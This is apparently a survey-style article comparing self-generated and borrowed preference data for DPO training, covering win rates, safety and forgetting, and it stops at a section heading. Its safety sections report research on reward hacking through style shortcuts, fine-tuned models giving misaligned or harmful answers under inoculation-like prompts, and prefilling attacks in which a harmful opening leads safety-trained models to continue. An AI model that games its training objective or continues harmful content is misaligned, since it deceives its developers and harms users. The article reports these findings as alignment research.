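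This success also supports a simpler explanation, that a model learns more from whichever source the labeller rates higher. The paper acknowledges that one model can be in different stages relative to different datasets, so the "stage" isn't a property of the model alone. The one failure came after Zephyr had trained for a round on its own pairs. Its responses won 58% of PairRM's comparisons, yet borrowed pairs then helped it more. When GPT-4 compared Zephyr's responses with the chosen borrowed ones, correcting for length, Zephyr's won 46%.

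With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, the test again worked in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the test selected self-generated pairs for Llama after a round of training on borrowed pairs, and training on the self-generated pairs cut Llama's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

### Differences between tasks and languages

An average over all prompts can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's prompts and split the AlpacaEval 2 results by type of request. The borrowed pairs were two UltraFeedback responses to each prompt, and the self-generated pairs were the best and worst of several samples from the model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork labelled both. Self-generated pairs led to a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on code, while borrowed pairs did better by 2.9 points on creative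 writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations.

The pattern is plausible, since a mathematical mistake is wrong in any style, while good stories can differ in many ways that one model's samples may not include. But the evidence is weak, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts in 16 categories, or about 50 per category, so a difference of three points could easily be chance. The mathematics figure also measures which answers a judge preferred, not how many were correct. The result for Baichuan2-13B is better evidence that self-generated pairs help with mathematics, though GPT-4 did the grading there too.

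Over all prompts, self-generated and borrowed pairs gave nearly equal results. Li and Khashabi also tried an equal mixture of the two, with the same total number of pairs, and repeated the comparison with a second model and with HelpSteer2, another preference dataset.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Borrowed | Self-generated | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
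| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

The mixture scored higher than the better single source every time, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Li and Khashabi report an average improvement of 6.03 points over single sources, but that figure covers only the Tülu model. The average over both models is about 4.5 points.

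In a more recent comparison, *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. *CROCO* then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and tested the resulting models on EuroEval, a collection of mostly factual and reading tests.

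With aya's responses, EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points over its starting score and often gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a sharp contrast to training on its own responses, but the per-language results show a smaller contrast. The team trained on each language separately and on all of them together, which gave 14 comparisons. In 13 of these, EuroLLM gained at most 1.2 points with its own responses, and in four, aya's responses did better. The average gain was 0.55 points with its own responses and 0.14 with aya's. Most of that difference comes from training on Italian alone, where EuroLLM gained 3.6 points with its own responses. Without the Italian comparison, the averages are about 0.3 and 0.2.

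Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap is due to who wrote the responses, not their quality. However, their reward model scored aya's responses lower than EuroLLM's in every language, so the borrowed data were also worse. They also sampled aya's responses at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM's at 0.7, which left less variety among aya's 64 candidates.

EuroEval may also be poorly suited to detecting a difference, since preference training mainly changes how a model writes. On open-ended requests, a version of EuroLLM trained on its own responses beat the original in all seven languages, with length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58%. The version trained on aya's responses was not tested this way.

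### The quality of the chosen response

If a stronger model's responses are excellent, their quality might outweigh the advantage of self-generated data. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of each response matters. They collected five responses, mostly borrowed, to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them from best to worst with the same Skywork reward model that Li and Khashabi used. They then trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations of these responses.

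| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 12.7% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second worst | 34.5% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |

Improving the quality of the chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the quality of the rejected responses shifted it by at most 2.9 points. A smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 5.7 and 1.7 points.

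Pan and colleagues support the result with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and suppose each pair combines independent draws from the two. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so its responses are only as good as the chosen ones.

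The formula doesn't single out the chosen responses, however, because doubling $\pi_w$ has the same effect as halving $\pi_l$. Pan and colleagues argue that rejected responses matter less because, in regions where chosen responses are rare, the distribution of rejected responses can change a great deal with little effect on the policy. This is true of only some changes, so the claim that chosen responses matter more depends on the experiments.

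Li and Khashabi found more evidence that quality matters. They kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, selecting them by quality, probability under the policy, the gap in quality between the two responses, or how dissimilar the responses were. Selecting by quality worked best at every size except 50%, so among borrowed pairs, high quality was a better criterion than closeness to the policy. But they measured closeness by summing log-probabilities without correcting for length, which favours short responses, so a length-corrected measure might have done better.

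### Who wrote the rejected response

Baichuan2-13B's results depended heavily on who wrote the rejected response, while the quality of the rejected response made little difference in Pan and colleagues' main experiment. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the policy could have written the rejected response itself.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues supports this. They kept the quality of the chosen responses constant and added self-generated rejected responses, which raised the win rate more when the chosen responses were good. With high-quality chosen responses, the win rate was 34.5% without any self-generated data, 39.4% when such data made up 10% of the mixture, and 39.2% at 20%. With low-quality chosen responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. With high-quality chosen responses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems,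 also rose from 80.8% to 82.2% and 81.9%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

A model probably gains from such pairs only if the rejected responses contain its typical mistakes. Suppose developers take a fixed, excellent chosen response and use a random response from the current policy as the rejected one. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight $\lambda$ close to 1/2. The policy's probabilities always add up to one, so

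$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The effect of lowering the probability of random samples from the policy therefore cancels out on average. Training then reduces to imitating the chosen response, with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pan and colleagues derive this result and check it on the UltraFeedback prompts, where DPO with fresh rejected responses reached 37.6% and plain imitation of the chosen responses 35.8%. On the Open Assistant prompts, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Deliberately selecting bad samples breaks the cancellation, because the rejected responses then differ systematically from what the policy usually writes.

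These experiments come closest to separating authorship from quality. The next table shows what each comparison keeps constant.

| Comparison | Chosen response | Quality of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: own or Qwen's rejected response | Same source | May differ |
| Pan and colleagues: added self-generated rejected responses | Same average quality | May differ |
| *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*: UltraFeedback or own pairs | Differs in quality | Differs |
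| Li and Khashabi: UltraFeedback or own pairs | Quality not matched | Not matched |
| Zhang and colleagues: EuroLLM's or aya's pairs | Worse when borrowed | Worse when borrowed |

No comparison keeps the quality of both responses constant. In the two that keep the chosen response constant, models mostly did better with rejected responses they had generated themselves. But when the chosen responses were reference solutions, Baichuan2-33B did 2.4 points better with Qwen's mistakes as the rejected responses than with its own.

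### Diversity and the difference within a pair

Zephyr's larger gain from borrowed pairs has two further possible causes. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models and are more varied than two samples from one model. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair may also differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* tested the effect of diversity by training Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These pairs were borrowed but, like self-generated ones, came from a single model. The responses were also good. A length-corrected GPT-4 judge preferred a randomly chosen Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time. Yet when used for the first round of training, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for UltraFeedback.

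After a first round of training on UltraFeedback, the ranking of the three sources changed. In the second round, Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5 points, Llama's pairs 8.6 and more UltraFeedback pairs 3.0. The paper concludes that diversity helps early and quality helps later. The 3.9-point gap between Zephyr's pairs and Llama's suggests that who wrote the responses also mattered.

The paper measures diversity as the average difference in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response. This difference fluctuated more during training for UltraFeedback than for the single-author pairs. However, pairs from a strong and a weak model would probably score highly on this measure even if all the strong responses were alike, so it doesn't establish which feature of UltraFeedback helped. The experiment may show the benefit of a clear difference within each pair.

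Li and Khashabi tried two ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses more varied, and neither improved the win rate. Asking the model for responses unlike its earlier ones led to a win rate of 21.4%, lower than before training. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%. The mixture of self-generated and borrowed pairs reached 29.4%. But the reward model also scored the more varied responses lower, so this experiment does not test variety at constant quality either.

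Geng and colleagues (2025) propose the "delta learning hypothesis". As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a model improves by learning from the relative gap in quality between two responses, which developers can create by using a larger and a smaller model. If this is right, pairs from weak models could improve a stronger one, as long as one response is better than the other. A stronger model trained only to imitate the better response would instead learn to write like the weaker model. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 datasets have a wide quality gap because they pair responses from a large Qwen 3 model with responses from a tiny one.

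Zhang and colleagues' own experiment offers some support. EuroLLM lost 2.5 to 10.3 points when it was trained to imitate the best of aya's responses, but its scores changed by only −0.7 to +1.7 points when it was trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse responses by aya. However, the researchers used a learning rate 40 times higher for imitation than for DPO, so the difference may not come from the training method alone.

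Pan and colleagues measured the effect of the gap in reward score between chosen and rejected responses by changing only the rejected response. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In a dataset with slightly worse chosen responses, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. But using much better chosen responses at nearly the same gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

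This suggests that a wider gap adds little once the pair has a clear order, but it doesn't refute Geng and colleagues. Even the pairs made from the two worst responses raised the Tülu model's win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. A model can therefore improve without good chosen responses, though the experiment doesn't show whether the chosen responses in those pairs were worse than what the Tülu model would have written itself.

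### How much depends on the setup

Results for similar models vary more between studies than between sources of data. Trained on self-generated pairs for UltraFeedback's prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in one study, while its close successor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.9 in Li and Khashabi's study. The Tülu model that Li and Khashabi trained on UltraFeedback's pairs reached 14.2%. Pan and colleagues trained the same model on a larger pool of responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, and even their worst combination reached 25.8%. The two teams measured different win rates for the model before training, 8.5% and 12.7%, so part of this difference comes from the test.

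One likely reason is how the pairs were chosen. If a model's reward scores follow a bell curve, the better of two samples is on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of eight 1.4 and the best of 64 about 2.3. Self-generated chosen responses can therefore differ greatly in quality, even from the same model. Drawing more samples also widens the gap within the pair, which makes the labels more reliable. Zephyr's disappointing result came from pairs of only two samples, so it may reflect this way of making pairs more than self-generated data in general.

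The strength of the penalty may matter too. The study with the large gain for Llama used $\beta = 0.01$, while Li and Khashabi used $\beta = 0.1$. The larger value makes the DPO weight fade after a much smaller change in the log-probabilities. The studies also used different labellers. Using one labeller for both sources is fair because neither gets a better-informed labeller, but a small model such as PairRM may rank two similar responses from one policy less accurately than two responses from different models. If so, the self-generated pairs had more wrong labels.

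The loss is another part of the setup. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that with borrowed pairs, both responses may be better than anything the policy writes, yet DPO still pushes one of them down. Their method, QRPO, instead scores each response by the share $q$ of the reference model's responses that it equals or beats, and trains the policy toward

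$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{q - 1 - \beta \log \beta}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is positive whenever $q$ exceeds about 0.77. Two borrowed responses that beat 99% and 90% of the reference model's responses should become about 9 and 4 times as likely, whereas DPO would treat the second as a bad example. The method needs self-generated responses only to work out $q$.

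Matrenok and colleagues tried each method in more than 200 settings, varying the model, dataset, hyperparameters and degree of mismatch between the data and the policy. On LeetCode programming problems, a Llama model based on Tülu 3 passed an average of 20.9% of tests before training. It passed 32.7% after QRPO, 30.2% after DPO, 22.3% after SimPO (which scores responses by their average log-probability per token) and 18.8% after imitating correct solutions. These differences between methods are as large as most of the differences between self-generated and borrowed data, so a result with one loss may not hold for another.

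The choice of judge can even reverse the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained aya-3B on its own responses, its win rate over the original model in English was 55.5% with one language model as judge and 47.4% with another. Answer length can also affect the comparison. UltraFeedback's pairs raised the average length of Zephyr's answers from 824 to 1,903 characters. The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the advantage of longer answers, but the correction is only a statistical estimate. In the second round of training, the win rate after this correction was 33.3% with Zephyr's own pairs and 29.3% with Llama's, while without it both were at 37%.

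## Effects on safety and on behaviour outside the training data

Comparisons of usefulness give mixed results, but in *More is Less*, a study of safety, self-generated pairs worked best for all six models tested. Wang and colleagues built safety data in seven ways from the same prompts, trained each model on each version, and counted how often the model complied with harmful requests.

### Seven recipes for the same prompts

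The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each first went through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. The team then used each recipe to make preference pairs from 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, and ran DPO on the pairs. They gave each model the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

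| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 2 7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest reward score | Model's own, lowest reward score | 10% | 14.3% |
| Highest score among eleven models | Lowest score among eleven models | 25% | 22.2% |
| Borrowed, chosen by people | Borrowed, rejected by people | 22% | 25.7% |
| Highest score among six small models | Lowest score among six small models | 39% | 28.3% |
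| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53% | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 47% | 54.8% |
| Borrowed, chosen by people | Model's own | 51% | 56.5% |

With 100 responses per model, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 18%. Small gaps, such as the one between 27% and 30% for Qwen2-7B, could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap between the top four recipes and the bottom three is far too large for that.

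Training on responses the model did not write cannot alone explain the worst results. Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 22% after training on human-labelled pairs, which contain none of its own text. The rate was more than twice as high after training on pairs that combined GPT-4o's responses with the model's own. This suggests that mixing sources within a pair does more harm than taking both responses from elsewhere.

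The two recipes that draw on a pool of models also often pair responses from different authors, but they did about as well as the human-labelled pairs. In those two recipes, a reward model decided which response was better. In the three worst recipes, the label depended only on who wrote the response, so the model's own response was always rejected, even when it was a good refusal. The harm may therefore come less from pairing responses by different authors than from labelling them by author.

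The dataset's labels are another problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that the chosen response in PKU-SafeRLHF is only the safer of two. A GPT-4o-mini judge classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. If such a response is paired with the model's own refusal, DPO trains the model to prefer the unsafe response. This could explain much of the bottom row of the table, but not the result for GPT-4o, which presumably refused most of the harmful requests.

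Scoring the same models by keywords instead of with GPT-4o changes which of the top recipes ranks first. Keyword scoring counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. By this measure, the pool of eleven models had the lowest average attack success rate, 36%, against 54% for self-generated pairs, and it was the best or joint best recipe for every model. The two methods can differ widely. One Mistral model trained on human-labelled pairs had a rate of 90% by keywords and 4% by GPT-4o's scoring. GPT-4o's scores are more believable, because a model can write something harmless without declining, or decline in unusual words, as the model trained on its own pairs did when it called an instruction "not appropriate for this platform".

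The comparison also leaves out how safe the models were before DPO, so it does not show whether the worst recipes made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

Wang and colleagues think the effect is specific to safety. When they applied six of the recipes to UltraFeedback's prompts, each model's average score on five general tests varied by at most about two points between recipes. But the model chose among fixed answers in those tests and wrote its own in the safety test, so the difference between the safety and general results may come partly from the kind of test.

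### What a training loss near zero means

The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were chosen over the model's own. When the model generated both responses, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective without achieving the objective's purpose. Here the model would do this by favouring GPT-4o's style over its own.

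For the loss on a pair to fall to 0.01, the chosen response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected response's by about 4.6. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.1, the difference between the two log-probabilities must therefore change by about 46 nats. If each response has 200 tokens, that averages only roughly 0.12 nats per token, which a shift in style can provide because style affects nearly every sentence. Training on the pair then almost stops, whether or not the model has learned anything about safety.

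The team trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, to measure how easy the shortcut was to find. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but when the model had written both responses, the scores for chosen and rejected ones overlapped. Across models and recipes, attacks succeeded often when the classifier's loss was very low and least often when it was moderate. Safety was also worse when the loss was high than when it was moderate, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety or the labels contradicted each other.

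This pattern fits the shortcut explanation but cannot confirm it, because a classifier can also easily separate refusals from harmful instructions. High separability therefore does not show whether the responses differ in style or in safety.

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the shortcut by removing possible cues, one at a time, from the pairs of human-chosen and self-generated responses. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they deleted stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs that GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test responses, even the nine-point change could be due to chance.

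None of the three cues seems to be the main cause, but each control left the other two cues in place. The controls also covered only the recipe whose chosen responses were often unsafe. If labelling unsafe responses as preferred caused the harm, no correction for style would have helped.

### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues found that self-generated pairs can also make a model much less safe. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most harmful requests, each write two responses to each of 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. They marked refusals as preferred over other responses and used a small reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts, solely to make it refuse.

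On those prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the remaining prompts were similar. In one example, Llama had written two short refusals when asked for an email advertising a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

The cause was likelihood displacement, which is most severe when the two responses are similar. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 48 nats on average for Llama and 59 for Gemma, and much of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Refusal rates fell whether the researchers trained the models only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals, so pairs of refusals were not the only source of the problem.

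They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the pairs least likely to cause displacement. Most of these contained one refusal and one non-refusal. Training on them raised refusal rates more than adding an imitation term to the loss did. The log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 28 nats for Llama and 46 for Gemma, so the filter didn't stop displacement. The probability apparently went to other refusals.

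By this count, the filtered set had about 18 pairs, fewer than one training batch of 32. The model therefore received far fewer updates, which could also have limited the damage but would not explain why refusals increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

Training on responses by other models did not reduce refusals. The benchmark includes responses from a variety of models, which people had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. Each training pair had a refusal as the chosen response and a non-refusal as the rejected one, and training raised the probability of the chosen responses. The difference from training on self-generated pairs may not be due only to who wrote the responses, because most self-generated pairs did not contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, and the learning rate for them was five times as high.

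### How distinct the two responses should be

Self-generated pairs gave the safest models in one study but made models less safe in the other. Pairs may teach safety best when the responses differ clearly in safety and little else predicts the label. This could explain the apparent contradiction, but neither study tested it directly.

| Pair | Difference in safety | Other cues to the label | Result |
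|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from a model that usually refuses | Often none | Few | Refusals fell |
| Best and worst samples from a less safe model | Probably clear | Few | Lowest attack success |
| GPT-4o's response chosen over the model's own | Varies | Author always gives it away | High attack success |
| Refusal chosen over non-refusal, various authors | Clear | Author is a weak cue | Refusals did not fall |

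This account fits the moderate separability of the most successful pairs in *More is Less* and the success of the CHES filter, which favours pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. On this view, self-generated pairs help because they remove authorship as a cue, but they become dangerous once the model is safe enough to give the same refusal twice.

Other differences between the studies could matter. For self-generated pairs, Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Wang and colleagues did, and their models had already gone through full safety training. A proper test would train the same model on each kind of pair, self-generated and borrowed, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Every pair would contain one refusal and one non-refusal.

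### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A model can behave well on standard tests but badly in contexts that resemble its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models fine-tuned on examples of narrow bad behaviour. Earlier work had shown that such training can also cause bad behaviour in other areas. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice.

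One proposed remedy is an inoculation prompt, an instruction that developers add to the training examples to make the bad behaviour appear requested or acceptable. They leave it out when the model is in use. If the examples contain wrong answers to trivia questions, the prompt might tell the model to answer incorrectly as a game. An obedient assistant would then answer incorrectly, so training on these examples should change the model's general behaviour less. This often works on ordinary questions, but the broader misbehaviour can return when the inoculation prompt or a similar one appears.

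To test whether unfamiliar training text makes this worse, the researchers had five models write wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. For each question, they ranked the five answers by how surprising each was to the model to be fine-tuned. Each rank became a dataset, so the five datasets ranged from the least surprising answers, mostly the model's own, to the most surprising, mostly from smaller or very different models. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on each dataset, with and without an inoculation prompt, and then asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions unrelated to trivia.

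When the inoculation prompt was also used at test time, inoculated DeepSeek models gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the least surprising data, 8.7% after the fourth dataset and 7.4% after the fifth. For inoculated Qwen models, the rate rose from 2.7% after the least surprising data to 15.8% after the fourth dataset. Models trained without inoculation showed no such rise under the same prompt. Their rates ranged from 17.9% to 24.9% for DeepSeek, with a slight downward trend, and from 5.8% to 17.3% for Qwen.

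A plausible explanation is that the inoculation prompt already makes the model write answers like its own training examples, so it has little left to learn from them. Answers by other models also differ in ways the prompt does not produce, so training has to change the model to fit them. Without inoculation, even the model's own wrong answers are unexpected, so authorship matters less. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of surprise and authorship, because the more surprising datasets also contain more text by other models.

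Direct comparisons between a model's own responses and another model's gave less consistent results. The table shows how often inoculated models gave misaligned answers when the test prompt repeated or resembled the training prompt.

| Fine-tuned model and task | Own responses | Another model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 2.1% | 18.4% |
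| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers, stricter filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a security course | 0% | 8.0% |

A model would have almost nothing to learn from its own unfiltered output, so the filters discard responses by arbitrary rules, such as a ban on a common word. The stricter filter rejected most of GPT-4.1's responses, which made the remaining ones more unusual, and Qwen benefited clearly from its own data only with this filter. In the insecure-code task, self-generated data also helped without inoculation, reducing misaligned answers to ordinary questions from 57.7% to 28.7%.

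All these models learned by imitation, not preference training, so the results suggest a risk of borrowed preference data but do not measure it.

### Forgetting other abilities

Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better, even without a KL penalty.

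The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor.

An example shows why self-generated data keep the divergence small. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 30% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar wording 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their current proportions, the model is always right and uses its usual wording about 97% of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.31)$, or 1.2 nats. If the model instead imitates a dataset that contains only the unfamiliar wording, it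 is also always right, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one closest to the model's starting distribution comes from keeping only its correct samples. They measure closeness with a divergence averaged over the trained model's responses. The best predictor of forgetting is the divergence averaged over the original model's responses, but in the image experiment the version used in the proof did nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

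Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and makes bad ones less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained models on science questions with four methods.

| | Only correct responses | Correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | Reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
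| Borrowed | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a preference loss |

Both methods in the top row preserved old abilities better and diverged less from the starting model. SimPO, which used incorrect responses from an external model, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on responses the model did not write can therefore cause about as much forgetting as training it to imitate responses. The result may not hold equally for DPO, which, unlike SimPO, uses a reference model.

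Forgetting can also be limited without self-generated data. In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the model least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the output of a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's result. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the training data pull the model from its starting point, and a dataset from another source could in principle pull it only a short way. The researchers do not know why moving further from the starting point causes more forgetting, and they did not test very large language models.

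*More is Less* gives only mixed support. One of the Mistral models scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU after training on GPT-4o's responses paired with its own, and 43% after training on pairs in which it wrote both responses. But it scored 47% after training on UltraFeedback's original pairs, in which it wrote neither.

### Responses that start in an unusual way

Training a model on responses close to its usual ones has a drawback for safety, because the data then includes few examples of situations the model rarely gets into. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal 9,999 times out of 10,000. If it trains on 10,000 of its own responses to such requests, only about one will start any other way. Training therefore has little effect on what the model does after a start like that, and it may go on to comply with the request.

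In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their base models along harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models produced harmful content more often, with the rate rising from near zero to over 50% as the beginning got longer.

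The opening words had a similar effect on models without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with an apology and a refusal. The model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal normally continues. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce the rate of harmful answers just by making the model more likely to open with a refusal.

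Qi and colleagues explain why common training methods change little beyond the opening of a response. People who write example responses don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, there are almost no bad continuations to penalise. The same reasoning applies to DPO on self-generated pairs. A low attack success rate on plain requests, such as the 10% for Llama 2 7B in *More is Less*, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will continue after an unusual opening.

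Borrowed or specially written text can fill this gap. When a rejected response is harmful, the model processes all of it through teacher forcing, and DPO lowers the probability of continuing at each step, but this does not directly teach the model what to write instead. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. A safety-trained model would almost never write such responses itself. Training on them changed the model's predictions deeper into the response and often made it more resistant to several kinds of attack.

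Later work suggests that models can detect harmful text even as they continue writing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's hidden state there. This state distinguished harmful from harmless text, and more clearly the further the response had gone. The hidden states at the response's own last tokens gave a much weaker signal. Models may therefore continue harmful responses less because they fail to detect the harm than because they don't use that information while writing.

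Borrowed preference pairs can also have effects beyond the opening of a response. Kumar and colleagues started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training others had removed. They trained these models on borrowed pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. They ordered the pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as easy if the model's own response was closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They trained in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference model for the next.

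This method lowered the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points and the average success rate of five attacks by 16.5 points, compared with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. It also extended the effect of safety training past the first few tokens. Both methods used the same responses, so the gain must come from how the training used them. The study did not test whether self-generated pairs would have done better.

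## Ways to bring preference data closer to the model

A developer whose preference pairs contain responses from other sources can train the model to write more like those responses before DPO, give more weight to the pairs closest to what the model would write, or replace the responses with ones the model writes. The first two options take little extra work because they reuse the existing pairs. Replacing responses takes more, because the model has to write new ones and a judge has to score them.

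### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first

When a model did not write the responses in the preference data, the developer can first train it to imitate the chosen responses, then start DPO from the resulting model, using a frozen copy as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommended this when they introduced DPO. It adds a round of supervised fine-tuning but requires no new responses or preference judgments.

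*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which processes images and text, on pairs that other researchers had collected for a different model family. Plain DPO learned slowly, and adding an imitation term to its loss made progress uneven. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO gave the lowest final loss and the highest implicit-reward accuracy. The comparison relies on these two measures, both computed on fixed pairs, so it shows that fine-tuning first makes borrowed pairs easier to fit but doesn't show whether the model then writes better answers.

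Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone leaves the rejected ones unlikely, so DPO can still squeeze the policy's other responses when it pushes the rejected ones down. Ren and Sutherland got better results by fine-tuning on both. Imitation can also harm the model directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that open model, reports that further imitation of reasoning texts by Qwen3 32B made the fine-tuned model worse, while DPO with chosen responses from the same source helped.

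### Giving likely pairs more weight

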